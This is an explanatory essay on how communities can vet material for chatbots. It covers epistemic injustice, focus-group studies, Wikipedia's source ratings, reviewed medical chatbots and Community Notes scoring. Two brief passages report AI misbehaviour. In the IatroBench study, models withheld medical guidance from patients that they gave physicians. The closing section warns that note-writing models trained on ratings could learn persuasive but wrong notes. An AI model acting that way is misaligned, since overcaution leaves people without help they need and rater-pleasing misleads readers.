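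A collection can have the same kind of gap if its authors know a condition only from the outside. But sometimes the affected community already has the words. *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (Goetze, 2018) discusses critics who object that Fricker neglects marginalised groups that have produced their own concepts. Such a community can understand itself without help, but it needs the people who run the collection to accept its terms.

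### Standpoint theory and its main objection

Fricker argues that people deserve a fair hearing. Standpoint theorists make the stronger claim that people in a disadvantaged position can understand some things better than people with more power. For example, a cleaner may have to learn how her managers think to keep her job, while they can do well without learning anything about her. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins developed a Black feminist account of knowledge in this tradition. As Kay and colleagues summarise it, she stresses the wisdom that Black women gain from lived experience and pass on through relationships and community, and she treats critical dialogue as a way to assess what powerful people claim.

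The main objection is that belonging to a group doesn't guarantee insight, and that members disagree. Standpoint theorists largely accept the first point. They usually treat a standpoint as something people reach by comparing experiences and working out their causes. Sanford's story fits this account, because she had misunderstood her own experience until she went to the meeting. A project that asks each parent to fill in a form alone would miss much of what parents can work out by talking to each other.

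Disagreement is a more serious problem. When two people in the same position contradict each other, their shared position doesn't show which of them is right. Someone has to find other evidence, or the collection has to include both views.

### What changes when a chatbot is involved

Kay and colleagues extend Fricker's ideas to generative AI and distinguish four problems. A model can repeat prejudices from its training data, and people can deliberately use it to fabricate material that discredits a group. The model can also misrepresent an experience because it lacks the cultural context, and it can give some groups worse access to information. They illustrate the last problem with a study in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, gave lower average death tolls for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants when asked in Turkish than in Northern Kurdish.

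Deliberate fabrication stretches the original concept. In *Evolving concepts of epistemic injustice*, Fricker (2017) explains that she meant the label for cases in which someone downgrades another person without intending to, although she welcomes some widening of its use. Kay and colleagues add that the AI version requires two errors at once, giving a person too little credibility and the machine too much. A "community-approved" badge could make the second error worse if readers thought it covered every sentence the chatbot writes.

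*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) sets three conditions that a system must meet before people have good reason to rely on it. The system must resist epistemic injustice, communicate its limits, and let users inspect and contest its answers. Doing well on one condition can't make up for failing another. A hospital's chatbot could cite every source and flag every uncertainty, and still fail because the hospital had excluded what patients know.

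They apply the framework to IatroBench, a test of whether chatbots withhold medical help that people need. In 22 cases, the test gave five models the same clinical facts, once in a patient's question and once in a physician's. The models gave the physician fuller guidance. In one case, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on reducing a dose safely, while a patient with the same problem received a generic referral.

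This isn't clearly testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, because the models may have believed the patient's facts and a physician may be better able to use the advice safely. Karnatak and colleagues allow for different treatment if the system is open about it and has a good reason, but the patient in the example got no reason. The test also counts against handing the vetting to an AI reviewer, because a standard AI judge found no harm from withheld help in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful.

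### Four focus groups on pregnancy and birth

The study by Balloli and colleagues, presented at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, asked health workers, clinicians and mothers about credibility. The 24 participants all lived within 100 miles of a large Michigan hospital and met in four 90-minute video discussions: one with eight health workers, one with five clinicians, one with four mothers who had a health background, and one with seven mothers who did not.

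The mothers disagreed about how far to trust clinicians. Some treated them as the gold standard, and one said she trusted her provider to follow the latest research. Others saw clinicians as a possible source of misinformation. One said hospitals take a very long time to adopt new evidence-based practices, and complained that staff had promoted induction after 39 weeks without mentioning its risks. She was criticizing her hospital for ignoring the evidence, not disputing medical research. The researchers cite work on routine episiotomy, a surgical cut made during birth, as evidence that hospitals can still lag behind professional guidelines ten years later.

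The groups also checked information in different ways. Mothers looked at who had produced it and whether that source was selling something. Health workers and clinicians put more weight on conversation and patient education. The health workers recommended a checklist called BRAIN, which has a patient ask about benefits, risks and alternatives, consult her intuition, and consider what happens if she does nothing.

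Despite these differences, participants wanted much the same things from a chatbot. The researchers' main conclusion is that trustworthiness must be "inspectable and not asserted". They propose labeling every answer with the type of source, the reviewer's role, and the dates of the last review and revision. They also want a public log of important changes and a way for users to report errors and receive confirmation.

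A mother who distrusts her hospital has to take its word if an entry is labeled only "approved by experts." A label such as "checked by a pharmacist in May, and by two parents who used the clinic this spring" lets her and a mother who trusts the hospital weigh the same entry differently. The project still has to choose reviewers, but it doesn't have to persuade everyone to trust the same ones.

The evidence for this is modest. The participants all lived in one region, and the researchers recruited them in English through Facebook groups and email lists. Participants were also reacting to a mock-up, and people who ask for review dates in a discussion may ignore them while caring for a crying baby at night. Even so, if a few people do check, they could catch errors for everyone else.

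### Teachers in Hawaiʻi and the history of a source

State schools in Hawaiʻi must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers use AI to prepare lessons. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu, one with a Hawaiian-language immersion programme. The teachers designed tools for checking AI answers rather than a collection for a chatbot to retrieve from, but they faced the same question of whom to believe.

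Half of the teachers had seen biased output in their own work. One had used ChatGPT to organize traditional stories for the year and found that it had mixed up two stories about the demigod Māui. When the researchers showed them an AI-written maths problem about picking pineapples, most found it offensive because of the role of pineapple plantations in the colonization of Hawaiʻi. But in one workshop, some saw no bias in the problem, and participants hadn't heard of the ʻohe kāpala, a carved bamboo stamp that an AI image had misrepresented. Many teachers in Hawaiʻi have recently moved from the mainland, so a panel of "local teachers" could include people who wouldn't notice such mistakes.

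Some teachers didn't think checking a statement against a citation was enough for cultural knowledge. A proverb can have several legitimate interpretations, and one participant explained that you need to know who the author's *kumu*, or teacher, was before you can trust one. Their group sketched a tool that would show a source's author and that author's line of teachers. Like the Michigan proposal, this is a form of inspectable trust, but a job title and a review date would do little to help these teachers decide whether to believe an interpretation.

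Zhao and colleagues recommend tiers of trust instead of treating all community members as equally qualified. Newcomers could begin with simpler tasks, watch experienced members and take on harder judgments as they show they can handle them. Reviewers who disagree should record their reasons and see how others judged similar cases. The researchers also warn against leaving all of this work to the most marginalised members, who often have the relevant knowledge and are already asked for it constantly.

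The teachers didn't agree on who should be in charge. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide. The teachers had volunteered to come after school hours, so those who dislike AI may have stayed away, and the workshops didn't include students, parents or cultural practitioners. The study is therefore better evidence that a community can disagree about who should be in charge than of what people in Hawaiʻi as a whole want.

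### Dividing authority by type of claim

Balloli and colleagues contrast two subjects within maternal health. Clinicians clearly agree on vaccine safety, but the best way to explain it varies by audience. Clinical guidance on diet during pregnancy may be limited or vary by culture, so users may need other ways to check advice. A project can go further and sort individual statements rather than whole subjects.

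Suppose the parents' group is building a page on sertraline, an antidepressant that doctors prescribe for depression after childbirth, and has ten candidate statements, invented here for illustration. The statements can be of four kinds. Clinical facts are about what the medicine does to bodies in general. Local logistics are about places, times and costs. Experiences are about what happened to someone and how it felt. Value statements are about what is worth doing.

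| Candidate statement | Type | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sertraline can take several weeks to work. | Clinical fact | Doctor who treats depression after birth |
| 2. Only a small amount passes into breast milk. | Clinical fact | Pharmacist |
| 3. Stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. | Clinical fact | Pharmacist |
| 4. The county clinic sees new mothers without a referral. | Local logistics | Clinic manager |
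| 5. Someone answers the clinic's phone until 8pm. | Local logistics | Parent volunteer, by calling |
| 6. The pharmacy near the bus station delivers. | Local logistics | Parent volunteer, by calling |
| 7. I felt worse in the first week and nearly gave up. | Experience | Parent who has taken sertraline, then the doctor |
| 8. Asking for tablets felt like admitting I was a bad mother. | Experience | Parent who has had depression after birth |
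| 9. Breastfeeding is worth continuing even if you hate it. | Value | Panel of parents who fed their babies in different ways |
| 10. It's better to avoid medicine if you can cope without it. | Value | The same panel, then the doctor |

The clinic manager knows the referral rule but is a poor judge of whether anyone answers the phone, so statements 4 and 5 go to different people even though both are about the clinic. For statement 7, the parent can check that the teller agreed to share the story, that it would make sense to someone in the same situation, and that it stays in the first person, though she can't verify what the teller felt. The first person matters because "You will feel worse in the first week" would be a clinical claim. The doctor doesn't change the story but adds which symptoms need urgent help.

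The panel decides whether to include statement 9 as one view, since nobody can approve it as true, and makes sure that an account from a mother who stopped breastfeeding and felt better appears beside it. Statement 10 looks like a value but suggests that the medicine is riskier than untreated depression, which is a clinical question, so the doctor reviews that part. The word "safe" also combines the size of a risk, which a pharmacist can supply, with a judgment that the risk is acceptable, which a parent has to make for herself.

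Under this arrangement the doctor and the pharmacist see five of the ten statements. This helps when clinicians are short of time, but the sorting also takes work and gives whoever does it a lot of power. A hospital that sorted alone could label nearly everything clinical, and a parents' group could relabel a false medical claim as experience. A sensible precaution is for one clinician and one parent to sort together and send any disputed statement to both kinds of reviewer. Neither the Michigan nor the Hawaiʻi researchers tested such a division, so the case for it rests on argument.

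### Who counts as the community

Parents would judge six of the ten statements, but this leaves open which parents. For a page on depression after birth, the affected community could include partners, adoptive parents, people whose baby died and women who will give birth next year. No panel could represent all these groups on every question.

Sorting by claim makes the boundary easier to draw. The relevant people are those who use the pharmacy for statement 6 and those who have had depression after birth for statement 8. Recency can matter too. Balloli and colleagues accepted only mothers who were pregnant or had given birth within the past three years, so that they would remember the care system as it is now. That limit makes sense for a clinic's phone line, but a woman who recovered ten years ago may still have the most useful thing to say about shame.

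Within these boundaries, the people who come forward may not resemble the rest. Someone with free evenings and a confident manner can become "the voice of the parents" without anyone choosing her. Kay and colleagues cite the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak, who argued that elites tend to presume to speak for the people they exclude, which leaves those people dependent on the elite even to object. The organizers of a parents' group can do something similar on a small scale, though they are hardly an elite. It helps to pay reviewers, limit their terms and choose some of them by lot. Anyone who claims to speak for others can also be asked whom they consulted and what those people disagreed about.

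Drawing lots doesn't protect small minorities, however. Suppose one parent in ten mainly speaks a language other than English. A randomly chosen panel of nine has a 39% chance of including none of them ($0.9^9 \approx 0.39$), and the panel would need 29 members to bring that chance below 5%. A single member in a reserved seat could still lose every vote by eight to one. It would be better to put members of the smaller group in charge of reviewing statements about their own experience, such as how the clinic treats people who need an interpreter. In the Michigan groups, one mother asked whether the tool would take account of the worse treatment that Black and Brown patients receive, a question that a mostly white panel of parents might not have thought to ask.

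Some of the people with the most relevant knowledge can't safely take part. Health workers in Michigan described women who don't seek help for depression because they fear being reported to child protective services. One mother worried that a doctor might use her questions against her. Such women are unlikely to join a panel that names its members, and being asked to attend meetings could add to the strain on someone already ill.

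A project can let women who are ill now contribute anonymously through a doula or support worker they already trust, and can ask women who have recovered to review the material. Both are substitutes for asking women who are ill directly, and each has its own bias. A support worker meets only the women who sought support, and a woman who has recovered knows that she got better, while a woman who is still ill doesn't know whether she will. The entry's label should therefore name the substitute, for example "reviewed by two women who had depression after birth and have recovered", so that readers don't assume that women who are ill now have approved it.

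## Reviewing contributions before the chatbot can use them

Once a project has decided who may judge which statements, those people need a procedure for approving or rejecting each item and for revising their decisions later. Some projects hold a discussion that anyone can join, and Wikipedia's ratings of outside sources are a well-documented example. Others leave the decision to named reviewers, as with three chatbots that researchers tried out between 2023 and 2025.

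### How Wikipedia's editors rate a source

Since 2018, volunteers on English Wikipedia have kept a public list, called the perennial sources list, that rates publications whose reliability they have repeatedly discussed. Each rating covers a whole publication or part of one, not a single article. A chatbot's operator could use such ratings to decide which websites the chatbot may search.

Discussion of a source usually starts when an editor asks about it on the reliable sources noticeboard, a public forum. Under the editors' guide, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Instructions*, a source generally needs either two significant discussions or one request for comment, which is a formal consultation, before it can go on the list. A noticeboard discussion with the source's name in its heading can count as significant once two people have commented on the source's reliability, so in principle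 two short exchanges are enough.

An experienced editor who took no part in a consultation can close it by writing down what the participants agreed. Whoever updates the list then summarises all finished discussions of that source. Formal consultations on the noticeboard outrank ordinary discussions, and newer consultations outrank older ones. Beyond that, recent, detailed and well-attended discussions get more weight. The guide sets no winning percentage, but editors following it should write "most editors" or "a few editors" so that readers can see how strong the support was.

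There are five ratings:

- Generally reliable: the source has a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy.
- No consensus: editors disagree, or the answer depends on the circumstances.
- Generally unreliable: editors should normally avoid the source, and should never use it for information about a living person.
- Deprecated: editors may not cite the source, with narrow exceptions such as uncontroversial facts about itself.
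- Blacklisted: the site is on Wikipedia's spam blacklist, usually because people kept inserting links to it. A blacklisted source also has one of the other ratings.

Editors can limit a rating to a period or a subject. They rate the technology site CNET generally reliable until October 2020, undecided for the next two years, and generally unreliable from November 2022, after it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. In 2024, 120 editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. They rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but generally reliable on other topics, including extremism in the US. More than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it doesn't intervene in such decisions, so the editors make the final decision.

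Wikipedia's deprecated sources page describes deprecation as only making explicit a status the source already had under the general rules, but editors normally also add the site to an edit filter and to the list of a program that automatically undoes edits.

Anyone who thinks a rating is wrong can start a new discussion. The list's first page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/1*, has an example. In 2019, editors deprecated a batch of sources associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, including the broadcaster 112 Ukraine. The next year, someone pointed out that nobody had discussed 112 Ukraine specifically, and after another discussion editors changed its rating to generally unreliable. Batch decisions save reviewers time but make this kind of mistake more likely.

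### What the list covers and whether it changed anything

The list had 356 web domains in September 2021, according to *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023). It had 880 by late 2025, according to *What did Elon change?* (2025), a comparison of Wikipedia with the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia. Sites rated "generally reliable" received 12.7% of English Wikipedia's citations, sites rated "generally unreliable" received 2.9%, and blacklisted sites received 0.04%, so most citations probably go to sites editors have never rated.

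That is partly by design. The introductory page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, explains that the list summarises repeated discussions and isn't a general guide to good and bad sources. A missing source may be excellent, or so obviously poor that nobody has needed to discuss it. Editors also generally leave out sources that have no Wikipedia article, so a clinic's leaflet or a parents' group's website will almost never have a rating.

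A community project would need its own list for sources like these. Wikipedia editors who write about video games already keep one, with extra criteria for their subject. A specialist publication can move from that list to the main one if it attracts enough attention.

Ratings also go out of date. On the list's talk page (*Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Archive 11*), an editor complains that the list is too long to manage and that some entries are based on discussions that are more than ten years old or had few participants.

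Other language editions of Wikipedia offer much less guidance on which sources are reliable. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023) found source reliability lists in 12 editions, but volunteers were actively maintaining only six of them. The Persian list had only 14 sources, and the French one gave no explicit ratings. In 2022 an EU team that tracks Russian disinformation reported that several editions, including the Spanish and Arabic ones, were citing pro-Russian sites that English Wikipedia had blacklisted. An operator who lets a chatbot retrieve from several language editions is therefore accepting different standards for sources.

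Some evidence suggests that the ratings changed what editors cite. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* found that after editors deprecated or blacklisted a source, the median lifespan of a citation to it on English Wikipedia fell by more than two-thirds. Automatic removal probably explains some of the drop, so the drop doesn't measure how far the ratings persuaded editors.

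*Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) used the list's introduction as a natural experiment. The researchers trained a model to predict a site's rating from how editors had treated the site. The model did notably worse with data from before July 2018 than with more recent data, which suggests that editors treated good and bad sources more differently once the ratings existed. But if most of the ratings date from after 2018, they would be harder to predict from the older data anyway, because the publications may have changed in the meantime. The comparison also doesn't show that the articles became more accurate.

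### The charge of political bias

Critics on the American right argue that the ratings reflect the editors' politics. In 2019 editors deprecated several outlets that supported Donald Trump, including The Epoch Times and The Daily Caller. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, has since called the list a blacklist biased against conservative media, and the writer Ashley Rindsberg has described it as the creation of one influential editor. When editors banned most uses of the *Daily Mail* in 2017, an editorial in *The Times* of London similarly suggested that they disliked the paper's opinions more than its errors.

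The editors reply that a rating concerns accuracy and fact-checking, and that a source can be biased and still reliable. Under their guide, they note bias separately. In 2010 they judged Fox News politically biased but generally reliable. They began to downgrade its coverage of politics and science in 2020, partly because it had played down the COVID-19 pandemic and reported on nonexistent "no-go zones" in British cities. The left-wing outlets Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone are also deprecated, while *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Daily Telegraph*, whose opinion pages are conservative, have the top rating.

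These examples are evidence against a simple rule that all conservative outlets fail, but they can't rule out a milder bias. Comparing the error rates of left-wing and right-wing outlets with the same rating would be a better test. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argued in 2023 that Wikipedia has taken sides on contested subjects, mainly against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and that editors more sympathetic to such ideas, or to conservatism, became discontented and often left. The same could happen in a parents' group if the people who lose arguments stop coming to meetings. The group's decisions might still be right, but its consensus would include only those who stayed.

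### Nurse-midwives in Rajasthan

When ASHABot, the WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India, can't answer a question from its collection, it forwards the question to several nurse-midwives. The paper *ASHABot* reports how 20 health workers and 15 nurse-midwives used the chatbot over 107 days in 2024.

The chatbot forwarded 264 questions. It could send an answer only after at least three nurse-midwives agreed, but questions received only 2.28 replies on average, so it sent agreed answers to just 19 (7%). That left the doctors, who approve additions to the collection, with very little to approve. Individual replies took 31 hours on average and agreed answers took 59 hours. By then the health worker had usually found an answer elsewhere.

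Nurse-midwives had several reasons for not replying. Most felt they had no incentive, financial or otherwise, and some found the questions too basic. Some worried about leaving a record of what they didn't know, so most ignored questions they couldn't answer instead of replying "I don't know". Others needed more detail, such as whether a dose was for the mother or the baby, and had no way to ask for it. One researched the symptoms of ectopic pregnancy on YouTube but never sent an answer because she had little time to write a summary.

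They also got no useful feedback. The chatbot thanked them for every reply, even a wrong one, and they couldn't see what their colleagues had written. The work was unevenly divided too. One nurse-midwife sent 244 of the 788 messages, and three sent none.

Speech recognition and translation errors made some questions hard to understand. Newer models would probably make fewer errors, but they wouldn't give the nurse-midwives more time. A project could do more by paying reviewers, accepting "I don't know" as a normal reply, and letting reviewers reply with a question.

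### Doctors at an eye hospital in Bangalore

CataractBot (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) answers questions about cataract surgery from documents that hospital staff have approved. The patient gets an answer within seconds, with a question mark to show that nobody has checked it. The operating doctor then receives the question and answer and taps "Yes" or "No" to say whether the answer is accurate and complete. After a "No", the doctor types a correction, and a language model combines it with the original answer. Patient coordinators do the same for questions about appointments and insurance. If nobody responds within three hours, the question also goes to a second doctor or coordinator.

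Every evening, a senior cataract surgeon receives a spreadsheet of the day's questions and answers, decides which ones would be useful to other patients, and edits the wording. The software adds the approved ones to the collection overnight. A correction needs two people's approval before the chatbot can reuse it, although patients can see an answer before anyone checks it.

*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) followed 318 patients and their companions for 24 weeks. Five doctors and two coordinators received 1,797 answers to check. They marked 76% as accurate and complete and 18% as not, and left most of the rest unchecked. Checks took an average of 160 minutes to arrive.

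Nearly all of this was waiting time. In the pilot, the senior surgeon estimated that dealing with a question took 15–20 seconds. At 20 seconds each, 1,797 checks would take 10 hours. In the follow-up, corrections arrived 1.6 minutes after a "No" on average, which adds at most about 8.5 hours for 319 rejected answers. The total is under 19 hours of work in 24 weeks, shared among seven people. The wait can still be too long for the patient. One user in the pilot pointed out that if a patient needs eye drops every two hours, an answer about them is useless after two hours.

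Reviewers marked 65.6% of answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the increase to the corrections. This seems likely, but the study had no comparison group, and the reviewers could have become more lenient.

Reviewers put the most effort into checking answers that would save them work later. They left 25% of logistical answers unchecked, but only 1% of medical ones. Many logistical questions were about one patient's schedule, so answering them added nothing to the collection.

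Two layers of review still let errors through. In the pilot, the senior surgeon approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and the chatbot gave it to three people before anyone fixed it. Contradictions were harder to handle. One doctor approved an answer telling patients to wait 10 days after surgery before washing their hair, and another corrected it to two weeks. The surgeon added the correction without removing the old advice, and the chatbot then answered "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10–14 days". Neither doctor was necessarily wrong, since they had different preferences. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest showing the person who approves an addition what the collection already contains on the subject, and keeping each doctor's advice separate.

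Official documents can also contradict each other. Three of the nine inaccurate answers in ASHABot's pilot came from discrepancies in government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses.

### Four university research groups

CHOIR is a chatbot for workplace chat that answers from a group's shared documents and helps members update them. Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2025) tried it for a month in four university research groups, one of them run by a co-author. When somebody posts useful advice in the chat, any member can ask the chatbot to save it. The chatbot drafts a text, the member edits it, and the group's director accepts, changes or declines it. Others in the channel can see the director's decision. The documents have a full version history, so people can see later who changed what.

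Members asked 107 questions, and the documents contained answers to 45 of them (42%). The other 62 could have shown directors what to write next, but most directors never saw them because students in three of the four groups mostly asked in private. Two directors wondered whether anyone was using the chatbot. In the fourth group, students asked publicly, and the director made 19 updates, more than any other director.

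Students kept questions private because they didn't want to look foolish or bother other people. They also hesitated to contribute because they found it hard to turn personal experience into advice for everyone. A parents' group could address these problems by sending reviewers a weekly list of unanswered questions without the askers' names, and by accepting first-person accounts without asking contributors to generalise from them.

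### Comparing the four procedures

| | Perennial sources list | ASHABot | CataractBot | CHOIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Any editor who joins in | Nurse-midwives, then doctors | Doctor or coordinator, then senior surgeon | Director |
| Speed | Two months in one major dispute | 59 hours for an agreed answer | 2 hours 40 minutes for a check, then a daily review | Not reported |
| Reviewer effort | Over 100 people in the largest disputes | 788 messages from 15 people | About 20 seconds a check | Not reported |
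| Typical error | Old or thinly supported ratings | No answer | Contradictory approved answers | Gaps that the director doesn't see |
| Last word | Editors, who can reopen any rating | Doctors on the research team | One senior surgeon | Director |

Open discussion makes sense for a small number of decisions that affect many answers, such as whether to trust a newspaper or a national charity. It is far too slow for checking a clinic's opening hours. A project can set general rules in an open meeting and have named reviewers apply them to individual items.

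Requiring several people to agree protects against one person's mistake, but only if enough of them reply. ASHABot's three-person rule might have worked with paid reviewers on a rota. A single decision-maker is quicker, but the collection depends on that person's time and preferences.

Users could contribute to all three chatbots, but a doctor or director always made the final decision on the material. Patients in Bangalore and health workers in Rajasthan supplied questions, and students could propose text. We can learn from these studies how professional review works in practice, but not whether patients or health workers would have chosen better material.

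### Reviewer hours for 200 items a month

Suppose a project receives 200 new items a month and wants two people to review each one. The monthly hours are

$$H=\frac{n\,(r\,t+d\,s)}{60}$$

where $n$ is the number of items, $r$ the number of reviewers per item, $t$ the minutes per review, $d$ the share of items on which the reviewers disagree, and $s$ the total reviewer minutes needed to settle a disagreement. Assume that reviewers disagree on one item in five and that settling it takes 30 minutes, for example ten minutes each for the two reviewers and a third person.

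| Type of item | Minutes per review | First reviews | Disagreements | Total hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer that the reviewer can judge at once | 1/3 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Local fact that takes a phone call | 10 | 67 | 20 | 87 |
| Document of several pages | 30 | 200 | 20 | 220 |

Only the 20-second figure comes from a real deployment, so a project should time its own first 20 or 30 reviews. In the table, disagreements about short answers take about nine times as long as the reviews, so clearer criteria would help most. For long documents, reading takes most of the time, so it would be better to accept fewer documents or only the relevant pages.

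If each volunteer gives four hours a month, the middle case needs 22 volunteers, and they also have to respond to review requests. When ASHABot prompted its nurse-midwives to answer, they agreed only 22% of the time. At that rate, getting two reviews for each of 200 items would take about 1,850 requests a month.

If approvals last a year and the project keeps every item, the approvals of another 200 items will expire each month from the thirteenth month on. Reviewing those items again in the same way would double the monthly hours to about 173 in the middle case. Having one person spend five minutes on each would add only 17 hours.

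A second reviewer isn't always worth the time. It makes sense to require two for medicine doses and one for a bus route. One is also enough for a phone number, if that person dials it. If each reviewer misses one error in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, two together miss one in a hundred. The benefit would be smaller with two doctors from the same hospital, who probably share some habits, than with a doctor and a parent, who are more likely to notice different things.

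### What a review record should contain

Reviewers forget why they approved something, and volunteers leave. A short record lets the next person check a decision without starting again. This invented example is for one of the parents' group's local entries:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Item and version | "Someone answers the clinic's phone until 8pm", version 2 |
| Reviewer | Parent volunteer 14 |
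| Decision and date | Approved, 5 November 2026 |
| Reason | Called at 7.40pm on two weekdays, and someone answered both times |
| Scope | County clinic only, weekdays only |
| Expiry date | 5 February 2027 |
| Earlier decision | Replaces version 1, which gave 6pm |

The group can keep the volunteer reviewer's name private and publish only their role. This gives some protection to people who, like the nurse-midwives, fear being judged, and the group can still contact the reviewer about a mistake. The reason should describe what the reviewer did, because "looks fine" gives the next person nothing to check.

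People are probably most likely to skip the scope field. If the Bangalore collection had recorded which doctor's patients each piece of advice was for, the software could have given each patient only their own doctor's advice on washing their hair. Wikipedia's editors use scope similarly when they rate CNET separately for different periods and the Anti-Defamation League separately for different subjects.

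The expiry date should depend on how quickly the fact is likely to change. Three months is reasonable for a phone number. A clinical entry might last a year, with an earlier review if the official guidance changes. A personal story doesn't go out of date in the same way, but the group could ask the teller every year whether they still agree to its use. The date also has to be in a form the software can act on. The chatbot could then stop retrieving a medicine dose the day its approval expires, but continue to give an expired phone number with the date someone last called it.

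## Approving material by votes across disagreeing groups

When people discuss or vote on whether a chatbot may use a source, the larger side usually wins. Bridging, a way of counting votes, reduces this advantage by approving an item only when people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. Its best-known use is Community Notes, which adds volunteers' corrections to posts on the social network X.

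### Why a majority is a poor test

If a subject divides 200 voters into sides of 160 and 40, simple majority rule lets the larger side approve a source that all 40 of the others consider dishonest. A higher threshold only partly solves this. If approval takes 84% of the vote, or 168 people, a source that everyone on the larger side likes needs only 8 votes from the other side, while a source that 70% of each side accepts fails with 140 votes.

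In Birdwatch, the Twitter (now X) pilot that became Community Notes, volunteers wrote short notes on posts they considered misleading and rated whether each other's notes were helpful. An early version applied an 84% threshold to these ratings. Mohammadi et al. (2026) describe volunteers marking notes from their own political side as helpful and the other side's posts as misleading. Twitter adopted bridging to counter this, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since launched similar programmes.

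### How the model scores a note

The algorithm predicts how each person will rate each note. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

where $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). The terms are:

- $\mu$, the overall mean: how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
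- $i_u$, the rater intercept: how generous this rater is compared with others.
- $f_u f_n$, the rater factor times the note factor: how well the note suits this rater's viewpoint. The product is positive when both factors have the same sign and negative when they differ.
- $i_n$, the note intercept: how helpful raters find the note beyond what the other terms explain.

Approval depends on the note intercept, because the other terms account for generous raters and for people supporting their own side. The algorithm receives no labels showing which side each person is on. It adjusts all the numbers together until its predictions are close to the actual ratings, and people who have rated the same notes in the same way end up with similar factors.

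Suppose the 160 raters on the larger side have a factor of +1 and the 40 on the smaller side have −1. Ignoring the mean and the rater intercepts, the model predicts $i_n+f_n$ for the larger side and $i_n-f_n$ for the smaller. For note A, which 90% of the larger side and 20% of the smaller side rate helpful, this gives

$$i_n+f_n=0.9,\qquad i_n-f_n=0.2,$$

so $i_n=0.55$ and $f_n=0.35$.

| | Larger side (160) | Smaller side (40) | Raw average | Note factor | Note intercept |
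|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 20% | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

Note B has the higher intercept, even though note A has the higher raw average. The intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, so the side of 40 counts as much as the side of 160.

A midpoint still lets strong support on one side make up for weak support on the other. A note rated helpful by 100% of one side and 40% of the other would also score 0.70. A project that wants agreement from both sides could instead use the lower of the two rates, which is 0.20 for note A and 0.70 for note B.

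### Penalties, thresholds and filters

Real data are much patchier than this, because most people rate only a tiny fraction of the notes. If a note has been rated by only ten people, who all have a factor of +1 and all call it helpful, the model could fit those ratings with either a high note intercept or a high note factor. The ratings alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

Regularisation determines how the model splits the approval between the note's intercept and its factor, by penalising large values. In the original version, the penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Explaining the ten ratings entirely through the note intercept would add a penalty of 0.15, and entirely through the note factor 0.03. The smallest penalty, 0.025, comes from putting about one sixth of the approval in the intercept and five sixths in the factor.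 One-sided praise therefore gives a low intercept even when nobody on the other side has rated the note. If both sides had rated it helpful, the factor couldn't explain their agreement, and nearly all the approval would go into the intercept.

Under the published thresholds, a note counts as helpful and appears publicly if its intercept is at least 0.40. It counts as not helpful at −0.08 or below, and needs more ratings if it falls in between. These thresholds apply to the full model, so the scores of notes A and B can't be compared with them. The current algorithm has extra stages, and in practice a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear.

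The same penalties pull a new rater's factor towards zero. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that this makes newcomers look politically neutral, and that the algorithm highly values agreement from raters who seem neutral. Treating newcomers as neutral keeps the estimates stable but could help someone who joins to push one side's notes. Meta, which built its system on X's code, counts a contributor's ratings only after they have submitted ten, according to its *Community Notes* page.

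Before the final count, the original algorithm also gave each note a provisional result and dropped raters whose early ratings matched those results less than 66% of the time. This filter and a similar one for people who had written poor notes together removed about half of the raters. They are a reasonable defence against careless voting, but they also exclude anyone who is often right when most people are wrong.

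Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, surveyed users outside the pilot to test the results. People who saw notes chosen by this type of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. The company used the same survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a later survey, that algorithm's figure was 26%, but the survey didn't include the 84% rule.

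Contributors vet notes in this system but don't govern it. X decides the threshold, the penalties and who may join, though it publishes the code and data so that anyone can check them.

### When AI writes the notes

Writing a good note takes research, so volunteers can cover only some of the misleading posts. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed letting language models write notes alongside people while only people rate them. The researchers, some of whom worked on Community Notes at X, argued that readers trust a note because of who rates it, regardless of who wrote it. They also suggested training the models on the ratings.

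They listed several risks. A model that learns to please raters may produce notes that are persuasive but wrong. Raters could face more notes than they can handle, and human writers could lose interest. The notes might also converge on a bland style that offends nobody.

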